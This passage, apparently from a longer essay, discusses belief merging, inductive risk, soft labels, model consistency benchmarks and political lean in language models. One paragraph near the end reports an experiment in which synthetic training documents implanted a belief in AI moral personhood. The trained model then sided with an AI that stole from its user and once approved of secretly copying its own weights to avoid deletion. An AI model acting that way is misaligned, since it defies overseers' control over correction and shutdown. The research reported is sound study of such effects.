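Training can also change how much a model trusts different people. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, showed models social-media posts containing claims that PolitiFact had fact-checked, and varied only details about the poster, such as whether the person was a line cook or an accountant. Two models fine-tuned with an open recipe called Tülu-3 became slightly more likely to doubt posters with lower-status jobs. Meta's own fine-tuning of one of the same base models had no such effect. The change was less than one percentage point, and none of seven commercial models doubted lower-status posters more. This is a small effect of one recipe, but it shows that two ways of fine-tuning one model can make it trust the same source to different degrees. Whether accountants post fewer false claims is a factual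 question, but deciding whether it is fair to doubt a particular cook because of how other cooks behave takes a value judgment.

### Majority or compromise

Suppose two guidebooks report that none of three species grows in a wood (000 in the earlier notation), and a third reports that all three do (111). The table gives the Hamming distances.

| World | First guidebook (000) | Second guidebook (000) | Third guidebook (111) | Sum | Largest distance |
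|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| 100, 010 or 001 (each) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | **2** |
| 110, 101 or 011 (each) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The sum returns 000, the majority's report. Under Gmax, the six worlds in the middle rows tie on the largest distance, and the second-largest distances select 100, 010 and 001. Gmax's merged belief is that exactly one species grows in the wood, which no guidebook reported. Gmax would give the same answer if a hundred guidebooks reported 000 and one reported 111.

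This looks absurd for mushrooms, but suppose the three digits stand for projects that a committee could fund. Two members want to fund none of them and the third wants to fund all three. Funding one is a sensible compromise, and a member who is always outvoted has some reason to complain about the sum. The arithmetic is the same, but the wood contains certain species whether or not the guidebooks are right, whereas *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* points out that there is no "true goal" for a committee to discover. Choosing between the sum and Gmax is therefore a question about how guidebooks go wrong in the first case and about fairness in the second.

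The same distinction affects how much weight each source should get. In *Belief merging in absence of reliability information* (2022), Liberatore argues that giving people equal weight is a reasonable default when merging their preferences, but that treating sources as equally reliable when merging beliefs is an unwarranted factual assumption. In his example, two sources rate how unlikely three scenarios are on a scale from 0 to 3.

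| Scenario | First source | Second source | Equal weights | First source counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

With equal weights, B is the most likely scenario. If we learn that the first source is twice as reliable as the second, B and C tie. So someone who knew nothing about the sources' reliability and assumed it was equal would draw a firmer conclusion than someone who knew more. Liberatore proposes trying every possible set of weights and accepting only what holds under all of them.

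With the drastic distance, this policy leaves two possibilities for the guidebooks, 000 and 111, because either side could be reliable. With the Hamming distance, it leaves all eight worlds, because they all tie when the third guidebook counts as much as the other two together. The policy avoids assuming anything about reliability, but a hundred guidebooks would not outweigh one. Someone who follows it has decided that avoiding an unjustified conclusion matters more than having an answer, and a forager who needs to know what is in the wood might disagree.

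### Why some merging rules need a dictator

Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez (2016), in *Impossibility in Belief Merging*, proved a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that several attractive conditions on a voting rule cannot all hold. In their version, each source ranks all the worlds by plausibility, with ties allowed, and an operator combines these rankings into one. The relevant conditions are:

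- **Standard domain:** a source can rank any three worlds in any order.
- **Pareto:** if every source ranks one world above another, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's ranking of two worlds depends only on how each source ranks those two.

If there are at least two basic statements, any operator that meets all three conditions makes one source a dictator. Whenever the dictator ranks one world above another, the group does too, so the other sources can matter only between worlds that the dictator ranks equally.

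A disagreement about the mushroom shows why.

| Source | Most plausible | Second | Least plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field guide | Death cap | Safe species | Other poisonous species |
| Forum post | Safe species | Other poisonous species | Death cap |
| Third writer | Other poisonous species | Death cap | Safe species |

Majority voting on each pair fails here because the results form a cycle. Two sources rank "death cap" above "safe", two rank "safe" above "other poisonous", and two rank "other poisonous" above "death cap".

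Suppose the group must adopt any ranking on which the field guide and the forum post agree. Both put "safe" above "other poisonous", so the group must too. If the group also puts "death cap" above "other poisonous", it sides with the field guide against both other sources. If it does not, then it treats "other poisonous" as at least as plausible as "death cap", so it must rank "safe" above "death cap", siding with the forum post against both other sources.

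Independence means that this source would win the same comparison however the sources ranked the third possible world. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez prove that a coalition able to impose its view on one pair of worlds can impose it on every pair. The Pareto condition ensures that all the sources together can impose their view, and repeating the argument shrinks this coalition to a single source.

The sum avoids this result by violating independence. Suppose a field guide ranks the worlds, from most to least plausible, "death cap", "safe", "other poisonous", and a forum post ranks them "safe", "death cap", "other poisonous". If each world gets 0, 1 or 2 penalty points for first, second or third place, "death cap" and "safe" tie at 1. If "other poisonous" then moves up to second place in the forum post's ranking, "death cap" drops to third and its total rises to 2. "Safe" now wins, even though each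 source still ranks "death cap" and "safe" in the same order as before.

For beliefs, this drawback seems worth accepting. The revised ranking suggests that the forum post's author finds a death cap even less plausible than before, and a good rule should probably take the strength of an opinion into account. But counting places is a crude measure of strength, because it depends on which other possibilities are on the list. The theorem also doesn't cover operators whose sources supply only belief bases. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez show that, for a language with two basic statements, such bases are too coarse to satisfy the standard-domain condition.

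A dictator is not always objectionable either, since a group of foragers ought to defer to a member who has seen everything the others have. That reasoning would not apply if the sources were voters. Under the theorem, a designer must give something up, and what to give up depends on whether the sources report facts or express preferences.

Even fairness between two sources is open to dispute. Mata Díaz and Pino Pérez imagine that Anne ranks four routes from first to fourth, while Bob prefers the one she ranks last and is indifferent between the rest. They think the pair should take Anne's favourite, because it is not so bad for Bob, whereas Bob's favourite is the worst for Anne. This is one reason they leave out the standard postulate IC4, which forbids favouring one source in this way.

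### The cost of a mistake

The best-known argument that accepting a factual claim involves values comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". For example, we should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a dangerous dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

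In the mushroom example, suppose that wrongly calling the mushroom safe is ten times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. Let $p$ be the probability that it is safe. Calling it safe has the lower expected cost only if

$$10(1-p) < p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

The model's original confidence of 0.85 is below this, and the normalised probability of 0.53 is far below it. Deductive Closure Training still labels "safe to eat" as true. At a probability of 0.53, this is the better label only if wrongly calling the mushroom safe is less than about 1.13 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe. Choosing the more probable answer has the same effect as treating the two mistakes as equally bad, even though the procedure doesn't specify how bad each one is.

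Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists had to decide whether slides of rat liver showed tumours, and some slides were borderline. Counting borderline slides as tumours causes more false alarms, while not counting them misses more real tumours. Deductive Closure Training requires a similar decision, because a double-check discards doubtful statements before the method compares the rest. A stricter check removes more invalid contradictions, but it may also remove the statement that correctly identifies a death cap.

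The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and let other people decide what to do. One of his examples was a polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inject a child and a vet about to inject a monkey need different levels of assurance, so no single decision to accept "this vaccine is safe" can suit both.

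Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Jeffrey seems right, but his reply does not remove Douglas's problem. The normalised probability of "safe" depends on an assumption of independence, and a researcher who tested that assumption by asking the model more questions would eventually have to decide that the estimate was good enough.

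Jeffrey's reply is a good argument against training on hard labels, which are either "true" or "false". A 0.53 probability that a mushroom is edible is too low for someone who wants to eat it, but high enough for someone sorting photographs to file it under "probably edible". If training on the label "true" raises the model's confidence to 0.99, both people will treat the mushroom as safe. The trainer has made a decision that Jeffrey would leave to each of them, and they can't reverse it because they no longer have the original probability.

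A soft label avoids this. If the target is 0.53 and the model's confidence is $q$, the usual training loss is

$$-0.53\log q - 0.47\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $q$ is 0.53. The trainer doesn't need to know how bad either mistake would be. Someone still has to decide what a chatbot should say when a user asks for a plain yes or no, but that decision can depend on what the user plans to do.

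Another reply to Rudner is that values do guide the choice, but they are epistemic values, which concern knowledge rather than welfare. Isaac Levi argued that an inquirer wants both to avoid error and to gain information. "Safe" is more informative than "safe or a death cap", so accepting it may be worth some extra risk of error. In the simplest version of Levi's rule, with $n$ possible answers, the inquirer rejects every answer whose probability is below $k/n$, where $k$ measures boldness and is at most 1.

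After normalisation, the mushroom example has three possible answers: "safe" (0.53), "death cap" (0.375) and "neither" (0.09). At the boldest setting of $k$, the inquirer rejects any answer with a probability below one-third, which eliminates "neither" but leaves both "safe" and "death cap". A cautious inquirer, with $k$ below about 0.28, rejects nothing. So Levi's rule does not support the hard label "safe" at any level of boldness, even if nobody is going to eat the mushroom. The inquirer must also choose $k$, and evidence about mushrooms can't settle that choice.

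Simplicity is another common epistemic value, and it is more plausibly connected with truth, since ranking simpler worlds first can help a learner. But what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary, or on what people tend to write if simplicity means having a short description under a pretrained model. These considerations can justify a rule for investigating nature, but they are not enough to justify a training label that someone will use to decide what to eat.

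### Statements with no agreed answer

In the examples so far, a fact about the mushroom could show that a repair was wrong. People disagree about whether moral beliefs can be checked against facts in the same way. Some philosophers believe in moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a merging rule could in principle arrive at those truths. But nobody can test whether it does, because there is no set of moral answers that everyone accepts.

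Wen and colleagues used the same search to label arithmetic solutions and to label which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. An arithmetic label can be coherent with all the others and still be wrong, but a calculation will reveal the error. People usually check a helpfulness label against someone else's judgment. If two-thirds of people prefer blunt advice and one-third prefer tact, labels that consistently favour bluntness may be easy to predict from one another. That would not make bluntness correct, and making the labels consistent in this way would remove the minority's view from the training data.

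VAL-Bench measures whether models are consistent on controversial questions without deciding which answers are right. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to extract about 115,000 pairs of requests from Wikipedia sections about controversies. One request in a pair might be to explain why the tested model believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other to explain why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A second model rates how far the two replies agree. The score runs from 0 to 100. A pair counts as 100 if the tested model refuses both requests and 50 if it refuses only one.

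| Model | Consistency score | Refused one request | Refused both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.9 | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 (chat version) | 19.5 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, pretrained only | 7.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but refusals don't explain why the Claude models did so well. Leaving out every pair in which Claude Haiku 3.5 refused at least one request raises its average slightly, to about 71. The model also often replied that it lacked the information to answer, which the judge could count as agreement.

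A model may score low without having contradictory values. The requests assign it a belief and ask it to explain why it holds that belief, so a model that treats them as writing exercises will argue both sides. The score also doesn't measure whether the values are good, so a model that always defended sweatshops would score as well as one that always condemned them. Gupta and colleagues accept this because they want the benchmark to allow for different value systems. Training a model to raise its score would therefore make its values more stable without giving any reason to prefer one set to another.

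Factual and moral beliefs are also hard to repair separately, because new information can change both. In 2026, a researcher used Slocum and colleagues' method to train Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents about a fictional research consortium that concluded in 2027 that some advanced language models count as moral persons. The researcher then asked the model 50 questions about an imagined AI system that had stolen from its user and complained of degrading, unpaid work. The share of answers that sided with the AI system rose from almost zero to 38 percent. Merely describing the consortium in the prompt had an even larger effect.

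In a simulated interview about AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person, although the documents described only certain other models that way. In one conversation, it also approved of secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. Its behaviour hardly changed in most of the workplace scenarios, even those where the interests of people and AI systems conflicted. The test used one model and about five conversations per scenario, so it gives only a rough idea of how far such a belief spreads. The implanted "fact" was also partly a moral claim itself. Still, deciding whether a model should keep such a belief also influences how it will behave.

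### Truthfulness and political lean

A developer might hope to avoid moral and political choices by training a model only to be truthful. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether such training would affect a model's political leaning. They trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones, using four datasets of scientific, encyclopaedic and everyday facts and three sizes of the small open model Pythia. They removed the little explicitly political content they found in the data. They then compared how the models scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

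The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the difference usually grew with model size. Fulay and colleagues checked whether this was because left-leaning statements shared a style with the true ones, for example by containing fewer words like "not". A simple model that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one dataset but not on the other three. Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the lean.

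One possible explanation for language models' left lean is that the facts favour the left. Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model will reject denials of climate change, which are more common on the far right. The usual ideas of harmlessness also emphasise fairness and avoiding harm over loyalty, authority and tradition. On this view, asking for political neutrality means asking for a less honest or more harmful model.

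The argument is plausible for disputes that depend on a factual question, but Fulay and colleagues' results fit it poorly. Their truth-trained models favoured the left on labour unions, where many of the disagreements are about what is fair, and favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. If honesty required a left-leaning position, it is hard to see why the lean would change with the topic. A model may instead have learned from its training text that certain political statements often appear alongside true ones. A rule that rewards coherence with known facts could then favour those statements without evidence for them.

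Hagendorff also attributes the lean more to fine-tuning than to pretraining. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) supports this in part, since fine-tuning moved all three open model families it covers to the left of their base versions. But Ceron and colleagues found that most base models already took positions that matched their training data, so both stages probably contribute.

Some researchers try to correct a model's political lean by training it to be consistent. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-14B, for discussing such topics in a balanced tone and for answering helpfully. Its score for even-handed tone rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, higher than any of the larger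 commercial models they tested.

This requirement works like an integrity constraint, and the researchers had to choose its contents, including which topics count as counterparts. For the training topics, they had another model write one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and gave the highest reward to responses midway between the two. Someone who thinks one side of a pair has better evidence, or that Obama and Reagan deserve different treatment, will see the midpoint as biased. Phan and colleagues can measure how closely a model keeps to the midpoint, but they can't use that measurement to show that the midpoint is right.
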